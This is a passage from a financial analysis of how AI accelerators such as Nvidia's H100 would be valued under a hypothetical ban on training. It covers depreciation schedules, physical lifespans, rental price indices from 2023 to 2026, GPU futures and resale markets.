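Other critics have also tried to show that six years is too long. DSHR's Blog (2025) points to Nvidia's plan to release a new AI chip every year, and to Bitcoin miners who raised their reported profits by depreciating mining machines over five years. Tully (2026) describes a report in which Chris Brightman, of the investment firm Research Affiliates, argues that GPUs become obsolete very quickly. The Bitcoin comparison is only partly convincing, because a GPU can move to other work when newer machines make its current use unprofitable, and a specialized mining machine can't. A training ban would make the comparison a little more apt by reducing the other work available to GPUs.

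### What the replies establish

Nvidia sent Wall Street analysts a memo disputing Burry's claims. According to National Law Review, Nvidia argued that customers depreciate GPUs over four to six years because of the utilization and longevity they have observed. This is relevant evidence, since customers know how long their machines run. But defending the customers' schedules by pointing out that customers use them is partly circular. The longest records also come from older chips, which Nvidia replaced more slowly.

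The accusation of fraud is the easiest part of the dispute to answer. Under US rules, a company that revises a useful life applies the new figure to current and future years without restating earlier ones. Usvyatsky explains that a critic who calls the old figure an error would have to show that it was unreasonable given what management and the auditors knew at the time. Later evidence that the chips wore out sooner would not be enough. She defends the accounting but not the six-year figure, and she expects companies that use it for GPUs to follow Amazon and shorten it.

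Cooper is not persuaded that the estimates are unreasonable. He notes that managers who choose too long a useful life eventually have to explain higher depreciation or a loss on early retirement, as Amazon did with its $920 million charge. This gives them some reason to be realistic. The safeguard is fairly weak while purchases are growing quickly, because the higher reported profits come first and a later management team may have to give the explanation.

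Cooper's point about residual value is a stronger objection to Burry's case. Residual value is what a company expects an asset to be worth when it stops using it, and depreciation covers only the cost above that amount. Suppose the owner of a $40,000 H100 plans to replace it after three years and sell it for $16,000, an invented figure. The correct charge is $8,000 a year, compared with $13,333 if the chip had no resale value. A six-year schedule with no resale value charges $6,667. Allowing for the sale therefore reduces the gap between the three-year and six-year charges by four-fifths, from $6,667 a year to $1,333. If the same ratio applied to Burry's whole estimate, which is a crude assumption, $176 billion would become about $35 billion.

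Even if owners replace their chips every two to three years, a six-year schedule may understate depreciation only modestly, provided that someone wants the old chips. Fewer buyers might want them after a ban. An owner that had planned to sell its chips after three years would then need to lower their estimated residual value and record more depreciation over the remaining time.

#### Moving old chips to easier work

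theCUBE Research defends longer lives with what it calls the "value cascade." A new GPU spends its first two years training frontier models. When the next generation arrives, the old chip moves to inference for customers who need quick answers, and in its fifth and sixth years it does analytics and other jobs that can wait. theCUBE Research concludes that a life of two to three years is too short, but it expects companies to settle on five years instead of six because Nvidia now replaces its chips so often.

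This scheme is a sensible description of how a cloud company can use a mixed fleet, but it is not a measurement of actual use. It also assumes that the newest chips are used for training. Under a ban, those chips would have to generate revenue from inference too. They would compete from the first day with the three-year-old chips that now do that work, and might push them into the lowest-priced jobs early. A limit on the production of new chips, which the MIRI draft allows, would have the opposite effect.

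Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has made a different argument, that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) reports that he said this at a conference in November 2026. Microsoft has made large software gains, and said in July that it had quadrupled the throughput of its Copilot workloads since the start of the year. Better software helps an old chip earn enough to cover its electricity. But if the same software runs on new chips, the old chip remains just as far behind them, and if every supplier makes similar gains, the price of the work may fall too. Nadella's argument therefore supports a long working life for old chips more than it supports any particular value for them.

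### How long the chips physically last

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three periods as one: how long a chip works, how long it earns more than it costs to keep, and how long its owner depreciates it. Burry is mainly concerned with earning power, while many of the replies are about whether chips still work.

The evidence on physical life mostly favors the companies. Jean Zay, a public supercomputer in France, keeps its GPUs and computing nodes in intensive use for five to six years. They are busy for 85 to 94% of that time, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026). The operators then reuse them for several more years on lighter work. Léobet and colleagues therefore spread the carbon emissions from manufacturing Jean Zay's 1,456 H100s over ten years.

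The ten-year figure is a projection for the H100s, which Jean Zay installed only in 2024, and the five-to-six-year figure comes from earlier equipment. A public research center can also keep a machine for as long as scientists find it useful, without having to match a competitor's price. Still, if intensive work routinely destroyed GPUs in two or three years, Jean Zay could not operate this way.

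Usvyatsky notes that continuous training may wear chips out faster than inference does because of heat stress, and that liquid cooling or steadier temperatures can reduce failures. Moving a cluster from training to inference after a ban might therefore lengthen its physical life slightly. A buyer would want to know how heavily the previous owner had used it.

#### Interruptions are not replacements

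Reports of frequent faults during large training runs can make accelerators look less durable than they are. A training job spread over thousands of chips usually stops when any one of them has a fault, so even a very low fault rate per chip causes frequent stoppages. If each of 16,000 chips caused one stoppage every six years on average, the job would stop about seven times a day.

A stoppage usually does not mean that a chip has permanently failed. Engineers restart the job from its last saved state. The cause may be a cable, a software bug or a memory error that disappears after a reset, and even a faulty module may return to service after repair. To estimate physical life, a valuer needs the share of chips that leave service permanently each year, by age. Dividing the number of interruptions by the number of chips will usually overstate that share.

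The stoppages still waste the owner's computing time, and a cluster with a bad fault record should sell for less. But they disrupt inference less than training, since the operator can send a request to another server. A cluster that was troublesome for training might be adequate for the work a ban allowed.

#### When clouds retire old GPUs

Cloud companies' retirement dates show how long some customers kept renting old chips. Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation* cites Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which scheduled its original machines with Nvidia's K80, P100 and P40 GPUs for retirement in August and September 2023. Nvidia had launched those chips between 2014 and 2016, seven to nine years earlier. Azure scheduled its V100 machines for retirement in September 2025, about seven and a half years after launch.

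These ages are upper limits because they count from the chip's launch, and Azure may have bought many of its machines later. A V100 installed two years after launch would have been about five and a half years old at retirement. The dates also come from a period when Nvidia released new data center chips less often. They show that GPUs can still have paying uses after their third year, but not that the average GPU lasts seven years.

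### When a working chip is no longer worth running

An owner has reason to switch off a working accelerator once its rent no longer covers its cash cost, the hourly outlay for power, space and upkeep. In a full data center, the owner may have reason to do so earlier. Suppose an old chip earns $1 an hour after cash costs and draws one kilowatt, while a new one earns $4 and draws two. If the building has no spare power, the owner must remove two old chips to run one new one, which raises earnings from $2 to $4 an hour. At a price of $40,000, the new chip would recover its cost from the extra $2 an hour in a little over two years of continuous use, so the owner could rationally scrap or sell the two old chips while they are still profitable.

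A ban could weaken this motive, because data centers that lost their training work might have power and space to spare. Old chips would then stay in place as long as they covered their cash costs. They might run for more years but earn less in each, so longer service would not prove that they had kept their value.

Recent evidence also comes from a market with strong demand. Microsoft said in July 2026 that customers still wanted more computing than it could supply. In a shortage, even inefficient chips get used, which makes long depreciation schedules look safe.

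The cost of equivalent computing keeps falling. Microsoft says its own Maia 200 chip performs 30% better per dollar than the latest generation of hardware in its fleet. Rajgopal observes that when the cost of computing falls quickly, book values overstate what old capacity is worth, since a competitor can buy the same capability for less. He also notes that when replacements become more expensive, depreciation is too low to pay for them. H100 rents fell in 2024 and 2025 and rose in 2026, so a single rate of obsolescence would have been wrong for part of that period.

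### Why the shape of the schedule matters

US rules let a company use any systematic and rational depreciation method, including one that charges more in the early years. Those arguing over three or six years assume straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount each year. National Law Review describes this method as an industry convention.

Rajgopal argues that a company would ideally charge depreciation in step with the value it gets from the chip. By that standard, the value cascade is an argument against straight-line depreciation, even though its supporters use it to defend long lives. If a chip earns the most in its first two years and the least in its last two, equal annual charges are too low at the start. National Law Review cites reporting that some H100 systems sold for less than half the price of new ones by their third year. Chips could therefore lose value early,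 as critics say, and still stay in use for six years, as the companies say.

One front-loaded method is *sum-of-years-digits*. For a six-year life, the company adds the numbers one through six to get 21, then charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second, and so on down to 1/21 in the sixth.

The table applies four depreciation schedules, each with no residual value, to an H100 bought in mid-2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network.

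| Date | Six years, straight-line | Five years, straight-line | Three years, straight-line | Six years, sum-of-years-digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | $33,300 | $32,000 | $26,700 | $28,600 |
| Mid-2025 | $26,700 | $24,000 | $13,300 | $19,000 |
| Mid-2026 | $20,000 | $16,000 | $0 | $11,400 |
| December 2026 | $16,700 | $12,000 | $0 | $8,600 |
| Mid-2028 | $6,700 | $0 | $0 | $1,900 |

Changing the shape of the depreciation schedule while keeping the six-year life lowers book value in December 2026 by about $8,100, compared with only $4,700 for shortening the straight-line schedule to five years. The two six-year schedules differ most after three years, which is roughly the age of the first large H100 clusters in 2026.

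Front-loading also has drawbacks. It would have reduced the book value of these H100s steadily through 2026 even as their rents rose. It would also lower the profits of any company with a fast-growing fleet, which may be one reason managers do not adopt it voluntarily. The $8,600 figure comes from the sum-of-years-digits formula and is not a market price.

#### Revisions and mixed equipment

A chip's book value depends on past estimates of its useful life as well as the current one. Suppose a company put the same $40,000 H100 on a five-year life in mid-2023, then, like Amazon, moved to six years in January 2024 and back to five in January 2025. Each revision applies only to the remaining cost. At the start of 2024, the book value is $36,000, which the company spreads over the remaining five and a half years. A year later, $29,455 is left to depreciate over three and a half years. By the end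 of December 2026, the book value is about $12,600, compared with $12,000 for a chip that stayed on five years throughout. The difference would be larger for a company that had spent longer on the six-year schedule.

Companies also group equipment with different useful lives when they calculate depreciation. International rules require them to depreciate each significant component separately, but US rules do not. Cooper considers this grouping a more serious problem than whether the estimates are honest, because it can make the early depreciation charges on AI infrastructure too low.

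Suppose $30,000 of the H100's cost is for parts that last five years, and $10,000 is for racks, cables and cooling equipment that last nine. The average life, weighted by cost, is six years. A single six-year schedule charges $6,667 a year. Separate schedules charge $7,111 in each of the first five years and $1,111 in each of the next four, so the book value in December 2026 is $15,100 instead of $16,700. After a ban, an outsider would also want to know how much of the book value belonged to the network, which a single schedule for the whole system would not show.

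### Reading a book value after a ban

A ban could lead companies to report very different losses on identical chips. Suppose that after a ban takes effect in December 2026, the H100 in the example has a fair value of $10,000, and its owner expects it to bring in $11,000 of undiscounted cash over the rest of its life. Suppose also that the owner tests the chip individually for impairment under US rules. Both dollar figures are invented.

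| Schedule | Book value before the ban | Write-down |
|---|---|---|
| Six years, straight-line | $16,700 | $6,700 |
| Five years, straight-line | $12,000 | $2,000 |
| Six years, sum-of-years-digits | $8,600 | none |
| Three years, straight-line | $0 | none |

All four owners have the same chip and the same prospects, so their write-downs differ only because some had already depreciated more of the cost. Adding up the industry's write-downs to measure the cost of the ban would therefore count some ordinary aging that owners had not yet recorded, and miss losses at companies with faster depreciation schedules. The owner on a three-year schedule would report no loss, although the chip might have been worth $15,000 the day before the ban was first proposed.

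A valuation therefore has to separate the write-down from the loss of market value. An owner cannot write off more than an asset's book value, so a lender or auditor can use book value as an upper limit on the damage a ban could do to a company's reported assets. The economic loss can be larger, because an old or quickly depreciated chip can be worth more than its book value.

A company might also respond to a ban by changing a chip's useful life. If the owner of the $16,700 chip decided that the chip had one year of use left, it would charge the full $16,700 over the next 12 months instead of $6,700. If better chips stopped arriving and the owner extended the total life to eight years, the annual charge would fall to $3,700. Neither decision would change the book value on the day the company made it. Under US accounting rules, depreciation is "a process of allocation, not of valuation,"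 and a new useful life only changes how the company spreads the remaining book value over future years.

Outsiders cannot find the book value of most companies' GPUs because the companies' filings have no line for them. Amazon (2026) reported servers and networking equipment that had cost $172.5 billion as of the end of 2025, but it gave accumulated depreciation only for all its property combined, including warehouses and trucks. The $172.5 billion also includes equipment with no book value left.

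The total cost of the equipment in Amazon's accounts had risen from $113.2 billion a year earlier, so at least a third of the equipment, measured by cost, was less than about a year old. Amazon has not yet seen how that newer equipment performs in its fifth year. A valuer pricing it after a ban could use the accounts to check what Amazon paid and roughly when, but would need rents, resale prices and expected income to estimate what it was now worth.

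## Rental prices of the H100 from 2023 to 2026

An accelerator's rent is the price of using it for one hour, in dollars per GPU-hour. Rents are the most frequent market evidence of what an accelerator can earn, because cloud companies and their customers agree on new ones every day. The same chip can rent at very different prices at the same time. In April 2026, Nvidia's newer B200 chip was at $3.68 on the composite index of SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks* (Tunguz 2026) reported $4.95 for the B200 that month on the index of Ornn, a compute-trading platform. Earlier that spring, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described customers competing to pay $14 for B200s at Amazon.

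### Four kinds of rent

The *spot* price is the rent for spare machines that the provider can take back at short notice. It moves with supply and demand. Commentators also use "spot" loosely for any short-term rent.

The *on-demand* price is the price of renting a machine by the hour, with the option to stop at any time. Providers post a price and seldom change it. When demand changes, the share of machines in use changes first, so the price can stay flat for months and then jump.

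Under a *one-year contract*, the customer pays for every hour of the year, whether or not it uses the chip, and often pays a quarter of the total in advance. The two sides negotiate the rent privately.

The *hyperscaler list price* is the on-demand price that a company such as Amazon or Microsoft publishes. It is usually among the highest rental prices, and large customers negotiate discounts from it.

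SemiAnalysis finds that most rental business by value is under contracts of six months or more. It considers the one-year rent the most sensitive sign of a tightening market because it reflects demand from both smaller customers and large ones that need extra capacity. The one-year rent is also useful for valuation because the owner receives it for every hour. An owner who charges $3.50 per hour on demand and rents out the hardware 60% of the time earns only $2.10 per hour of ownership.

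Longer commitments usually bring lower rents. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares contracts by yearly revenue per megawatt of capacity. CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million, recent three-year contracts at IREN, another neocloud, brought in over $20 million, and several five-year contracts brought in between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. SemiAnalysis estimates that 50 megawatts can power about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At that density, the rents are roughly $9.50, $4.80 and $2.30 to $4.40 per GPU-hour, respectively. The gap is large, though the conversion is crude because the contracts differ in chips and dates.

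### The H100 series

The figures below come from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* and the price history published with it. The composite combines many providers' prices into one number. The contract ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile, and the last column is each range's midpoint.

| Period | Composite | On-demand | One-year contract | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
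| First half of 2023 | no figure | no figure | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | no figure | $2.65–3.30 | $2.98 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 | $2.35 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.00 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $3.60 | $2.70–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 | $1.95 |
| July 2025 | $2.79 | $2.25–3.00 | $1.70–2.00 | $1.85 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 |
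| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.78 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | sold out | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 |
| April 2026 | no figure | sold out | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 |

Popular accounts often give a higher starting price for the H100, at $8 or more during the shortage that followed its launch. LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* dates a rate of around $8 to early 2024. SemiAnalysis' composite was $5.78 for that quarter, so $8 was probably an asking price at the expensive end of the market. Customers on one-year contracts were paying about $2.80.

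Comparing a price in one of these columns with a later price in another gives a misleading trend. The one-year contract price in October 2025 ($1.70) was 64% below the composite in mid-2024 ($4.77), but one-year contracts alone fell by 28% over that period. By March 2026 they were back at their mid-2024 level, while the composite was 41% below its mid-2024 level.

The two measures also diverged during the recovery. Between October 2025 and March 2026, one-year contract rents rose by 38%, their largest rise since the H100 came out, while the composite fell by four cents. On-demand machines had sold out by then, but many providers had not changed their posted prices. A valuer using the composite would have missed the rise in contract rents.

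#### Readings from autumn 2026

Other indices cover the rest of 2026. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that Ornn's H100 rent was $3.28 on September 7, up from $2.69 a month earlier. On October 16, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave $2.74 for an unnamed index of completed rentals at neoclouds. That index had fallen 1.8% in a week and risen 4.6% in 30 days, so it must have been about $2.79 on October 9 and $2.62 in mid-September.

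The two reports probably use indices that cover different sets of deals, since a single index would imply that H100 rents dropped by a fifth in nine days. Rents of about $2.60 to $2.80 fairly describe completed neocloud rentals that autumn, but not the whole market. H100 rents rose again in the last week of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

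### Why rents fell until late 2025

The most widely accepted explanation for the fall in prices is that supply caught up with demand. LeoDex attributes the early peak to demand far above what Nvidia could deliver, and Introl's *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* attributes the later fall to supply reaching demand. A fall in demand would explain the prices equally well. Introl, which sells data center services, also suggests that demand fell because companies could adapt free models such as Llama and DeepSeek instead of training their own from scratch.

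Newer chips played some part. SemiAnalysis describes neoclouds competing hard on price to fill their H100s before the next generation arrived. Competition from Blackwell chips such as the B200 cannot account for most of the decline, because more than three-quarters of the fall in one-year rents had happened by the end of 2024, before B200s were widely available to rent. The expectation of better chips may have mattered more than the chips themselves, but nobody has measured that expectation.

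Price cuts by the large clouds are easier to see in the data. In June 2025, Amazon's cloud announced cuts of up to 45% on its Nvidia machines. The composite then fell from $3.34 in the second quarter to $2.79 in July, while the midpoint for one-year contracts fell by only ten cents. The composite gives the large clouds extra weight, so a cut in their list prices would have this effect. The cut changed advertised prices much more than what contract customers paid.

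Resold reservations are the most speculative of the usual causes. During the shortage, some companies reserved more computing capacity than they needed and later sublet the surplus below the market price. Tunguz lists discounted sales by startups that overbought among the hidden influences on GPU rents. No public index reports resales separately, so their effect on the 2024 price is a guess.

Introl cites an estimate that an investor needed at least $1.65 an hour to recover the cost of an H100 and more than $2.85 to beat the stock market. At the October 2025 low, the midpoint of rental prices was $1.70, and at least a quarter of contracts were below $1.65. These thresholds matter when deciding whether to buy a chip, but owners will usually keep renting out chips they already have at any price above cash cost.

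### Why rents rose in 2026

Nearly 90% of the price increase from October 2025 to March 2026 came after January. SemiAnalysis attributes it to a surge in demand for inference, particularly from AI agents, which carry out long tasks by calling a model many times. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in one quarter. Image and video generation also added to demand, as did open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

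The supply of rentable chips shrank at the same time. AI companies renewed their contracts for H100 clusters, some for as long as four years, instead of returning the chips to the market. Renters with on-demand machines also kept them. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half of the providers it asked were completely sold out.

Expensive memory also pushed up rental prices. SemiAnalysis estimated that memory prices rose sixfold in the year to May 2026. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the parts, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters because they no longer expected good enough returns. Their customers then had to compete for chips already in service.

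The rents, the shortage of machines and the memory prices are observations, but how much of the rise each cause explains is conjecture, because the causes arose within weeks of one another. SemiAnalysis also arranges rentals between AI companies and neoclouds, so it has unusually direct knowledge of the market, but its account relies partly on anecdotes from deals it was trying to close.

Ornn has proposed that demand for running open-weight models could help older chips in particular hold their rents. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. Running such a model on rented hardware costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens (the fragments of text a model produces) if the chips are always busy. Such work is a plausible source of lasting demand for H100s,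 although few customers keep a chip fully busy.

Some of the demand also comes from training. SemiAnalysis says H100s can offer the best value for training jobs, while very large models run best on the latest systems. A valuer should therefore not treat the whole 2026 recovery as evidence of demand for permitted uses.

### Newer chips and the cooling of November 2026

Rents for newer chips rose faster than the H100's. The table gives Ornn's readings for 2026. The H200 is an H100 with more memory, and the B300 is a stronger version of the B200.

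| Date | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late April | no figure | about $3.15 | $4.95 | no figure |
| September 7 | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 | no figure |
| November 23 | no figure | $6.53 | $9.07 | $10.87 |

The April figures are from Tunguz, who saw the widening gap between the B200 and the H200 as a sign that older chips were losing value. By September the gap had grown from $1.80 to $2.19, but the H200's own rent had risen by 45%, so an older chip can earn more even as the gap widens. SemiAnalysis and Silicon Data, a GPU price-data company, publish separate indices for the much older A100. A valuer should use these instead of scaling down the H100's rent.

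The November figures come from *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) and were already below their peaks. The B200's price had fallen 8.8% and the H200's 16% since early November, and the B300's had fallen 24% since mid-October.

SpaceX, a large lessor of AI hardware, had just cut its rent for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 to between $10 and $12. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that its largest customers already paid about that much, so small customers no longer paid extra for scarcity. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX offered them to other tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rent.

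SemiAnalysis then found that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November, the first monthly drop for most contracts. According to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), the firm attributes this to new supply and does not think demand has weakened. SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts of capacity, Nvidia's partners are adding more than 600 megawatts, and about 300 megawatts has lost its overseas tenants because of new US export rules.

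Part of the fall may also be due to earlier prices having overstated the market rate. For most of 2026, large AI companies took nearly all new capacity on five-year contracts, leaving so few shorter deals that their prices were badly distorted. With more chips on offer, buyers can bargain again. If so, only a few desperate customers paid some of the very high Blackwell rents seen earlier in the autumn, and a valuer should be reluctant to apply those rents to thousands of chips.

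Elon Musk disputes that there is a single trend. In EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), he reports falling prices for deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer and rising prices for some tightly connected clusters. He runs SpaceX, which rents out GPUs, so he has an interest in saying this, but the claim is consistent with how the hardware works. Fast networks are scarce and mainly useful for training, so the rental price of a cluster that includes one may be a poor guide to what the same chips would earn under a ban.

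### How the indices differ

| Index | Inputs | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis one-year H100 | Monthly survey of over 100 providers, buyers and sellers | Range for one contract length, checked against actual deals | Relies on what respondents report |
| SemiAnalysis composite | Prices from clouds and marketplaces, plus the contract survey for the H100 | Hourly weighted mean, with hyperscalers counting for more | Posted prices change late |
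| Silicon Data | Prices from cloud companies, data centers and private rentals | Daily standardized hourly rent | Result depends on how it adjusts unlike deals |
| Ornn | Completed rentals | Index of prices actually paid | A few deals can move it when trading is thin |

To calculate its composite, SemiAnalysis reduces each provider's prices to one for each hour, then combines them so that a provider entering or leaving the sample does not move the index by itself. If a source stops reporting, SemiAnalysis keeps using its last price for a limited time. It blends in new survey results gradually and rejects any price that jumps by an implausible amount.

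These safeguards normally keep faulty data out of the index. If a government announced a ban, they could also keep out a real, sudden fall in rents. The composite could then stay too high for a time, and a valuer would do better to look at individual deals.

Going by 杨's description in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*, Silicon Data's inputs are the broadest of the four. Standardizing them means estimating what each deal would have cost on common terms, which makes the index easier to use for other purposes but harder for an outsider to check. Ornn relies on completed rentals, which avoids asking prices that nobody pays. Its H100 index still rose 22% in the month to September 7, so a single day's reading can depend on chance.

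#### Why one index read $2.74 and another $3.53

In mid-October 2026, the neocloud index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74, while the median advertised on-demand rate was $3.53, or 29% higher. EconoTimes warns against comparing the two directly, since they are constructed differently.

The lower figure reflects the prices customers paid, after any discounts, with larger rentals weighted more heavily. The higher figure is the median of 36 advertised rates from 34 providers. It includes the premium for being able to cancel at any time, and each listing is weighted equally, regardless of how many chips it covers.

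The weighting alone can create a large gap. Suppose one provider rents out 9,000 chips at $2.60 and nine small ones rent out 100 each at $3.50. The average weighted by volume is $2.68, and the median listing is $3.50. An owner hoping to rent out thousands of chips should expect a price closer to $2.68.

### Futures on GPU-hours

A futures contract fixes a price today for something delivered or measured later. Futures on GPU rents would let owners protect themselves against falling rents, and would give valuers a public forecast on which traders have staked money. In 2026, two of the largest exchange companies announced plans for such futures.

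CME Group chose Silicon Data's indices. It planned separate contracts for the H100 and the B200 (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*). Each would cover one month's rental of one type of chip (财联社, 2026, *AI算力开启金融化时代*). At $2.74 an hour, a 30-day month of H100 time is worth about $2,000. An owner who sold a contract at that price would gain about $530 if the index then averaged $2.00, which would make up for lower rent on one chip. The gain would not fully cover the loss if the owner's rent fell further than the index.

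Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), the other company, announced on May 19 that it would base its contracts on Ornn's index. LeoDex reports that the contracts would cover several chips, including the H100 and H200.

Neither plan has moved quickly. In August, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, asked for public comment on compute contracts, according to PYMNTS's *CFTC Prepares to Draft Rules for Trading Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). CME then missed its October launch because it did not have approval, according to The Information's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*. The CFTC had received more than 100 responses by October 29, according to Srinivasan's *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (2026). Srinivasan's *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* (2026)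 reports that two smaller exchanges, Nodal and Architect, were also seeking approval in mid-November.

Silicon Data already publishes estimates of future rents up to 36 months ahead. These could help a valuer who needs more than today's price, but they are weaker evidence than trades. Traders can store oil for later sale, which ties its future price to its present one, but nobody can store an unused GPU-hour. Even in a busy futures market, future rents would therefore depend almost entirely on what traders expect.

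Those expectations would include the chance of a ban, so futures prices could help a valuer estimate how much traders feared one, but not what the chip would have earned without a ban.

### Choosing a reference rent

The choice of valuation date can change an H100's estimated value by more than a year of aging does. Suppose an H100 bought in October 2023 will work for five years and has no resale value. Its owner rents it out for every hour, the rent falls by 25% a year from the reference level, and the cash cost is $0.50 an hour. The table discounts the remaining income at 10% a year. All these figures except the reference rents are invented.

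| Kind of rent | October 2025, three years left | October 2026, two years left |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contracts (2025) or completed rentals (2026) | $18,200 at $1.70 an hour | $29,100 at $2.74 an hour |
| Advertised on-demand | $33,600 at $2.60 an hour | $39,700 at $3.53 an hour |

In the first row, the chip is worth 60% more in October 2026 although it is a year older. A government that based compensation on the later date would pay an owner of 10,000 such chips about $109 million more.

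Part of the increase comes from comparing one-year contracts with completed rentals that may have been shorter. If one-year rents in October 2026 were at their April midpoint of $2.40, the chip would be worth $24,500, still 35% more than the year before.

The kind of rent affects the value at least as much as the date does. In October 2025, switching from contract rents to advertised ones adds $15,400, while waiting a year adds $10,900. The values in the advertised row are too high on both dates, because no on-demand provider rents out every chip for every hour.

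A valuer can limit these errors by choosing the reference rent in a fixed order:

1. Find rents for the same chip. In September 2026 the H100 rented for 72% of the H200's price on Ornn's index. Applying that ratio to the H200's November rent would give $4.70, far more than any H100 reading that autumn.
2. Match the contract length and the size of cluster. A five-year contract and a three-month one can differ by a factor of two or more, and a few dozen chips are not a guide to 20,000 on a fast network.
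3. Use completed rentals or surveyed contracts where they exist. Advertised prices can serve as a check, or as a last resort after a deduction for discounts and empty hours.
4. Average the readings over about three months, ending before a ban became likely. Tunguz believes that short-term rents lead contract rents by about 90 days. He offers no test of this, but a three-month window would allow for some delay as well as for sudden jumps.
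5. Report a range, with the rent and the source behind each end of it.

Suppose a government first proposed a ban in late October 2026. Reports on completed H100 rentals between early August and mid-October give five stated or implied prices, from $2.62 to $3.28, with an average of $2.82. The average is rough because the prices come from indices that may not cover the same deals. On the assumptions above, it values the chip at about $30,200. For the low end of a range, the valuer could use the April one-year midpoint of $2.40, in case the completed rentals were mostly short ones, and for the high end, Ornn's $3.28. The chip's value without a ban would then be reported as $24,500 to $36,300.

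## Resale prices and what lenders assume

Used H100s tend to sell for less than they are worth to an owner who keeps renting them out. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), who built a computing cluster entirely from second-hand parts, put the price of a used H100 without its server at $18,500 in March 2026. The rental calculation gave $24,500 even at that spring's contract rents.

### How owners sell used accelerators

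An owner can sell through a broker, who finds a buyer for a fee, or to a refurbisher, who tests and repairs equipment before reselling it. Online marketplaces are a newer option. Compute Exchange, which already matched customers with rentable GPUs, opened a marketplace for used H100s and A100s in July 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026), the company says buyers have asked for anything from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs. Completed sales would be better evidence of demand, since a request doesn't commit anyone to buy. An auction is quicker than any of these options, but the seller must accept whatever the bidders present will pay.

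Owners can also dismantle servers and sell the processors, memory modules and network cards separately. Cao and colleagues bought all of these used. Nvidia packages a GPU's own memory with its processor, so a dismantler cannot reuse that memory elsewhere, but ordinary server memory can go into another machine.

Resale price also depends on the form in which the hardware is sold. Some data center GPUs are cards that fit a standard slot. Others are modules that work only on a matching board, usually in a server with eight of them, so a loose module is of little use to a buyer without that board. Some owners offer whole racks. In October 2026, Core 4 Solutions listed 300 racks on eBay for $59.7 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. The racks held 9,600 A100s and 4,200 AMD processors, which works out to about $6,200 per GPU with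 the servers included. This is an asking price, and a buyer for the whole lot would surely bargain.

### The DumpsterCluster

The lowest prices come from Cao and colleagues, who ran inference for a year on DumpsterCluster, a machine with 128 V100 GPUs. The V100 is two generations older than the H100. The team paid $170 to $215 per GPU in mid-2024 and about $32,000 for the whole cluster. By March 2026 the same cluster would have cost about $22,000.

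The team also collected eBay prices for two older chips and fitted a curve to each:

P(t) = P₀ · e^(−(t/τ)^β)

P₀ is the launch price and t is the number of months since launch. The constant τ is the age at which the price has fallen to 37% of P₀. If β is above 1, the price falls at an increasing rate as the chip ages.

| | V100 16GB | A100 40GB |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | May 2018, $10,000 | May 2020, $12,000 |
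| τ | 48.3 months | 61.7 months |
| β | 2.43 | 4.66 |
| Price in March 2026 | $60 | $1,900 |
| Total fall | 99.4% | 84.2% |
| Curve extended to March 2027 | about $12 | about $280 |
| Curve extended to March 2028 | under $2 | about $10 |

The March 2026 prices are useful, but the curves are unreliable for forecasting. The team had no prices from the first three or four years of either chip's life, because few owners were selling then, so the early part of each curve is a guess. The later part doesn't match the team's own purchases. The V100 curve gives about $720 for May 2024, when the team paid $215, though a bulk discount may explain some of the difference.

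Those purchases also don't show prices falling markedly faster over time. The V100's price fell by an average of 5.2% a month from launch to May 2024, and 5.6% a month from then to March 2026. A valuer who extended the A100's price curve would write the A100 down to $10 by 2028, even though at least one cloud company has a customer for A100s into 2029.

### Why an A100 can sell for a few months' income

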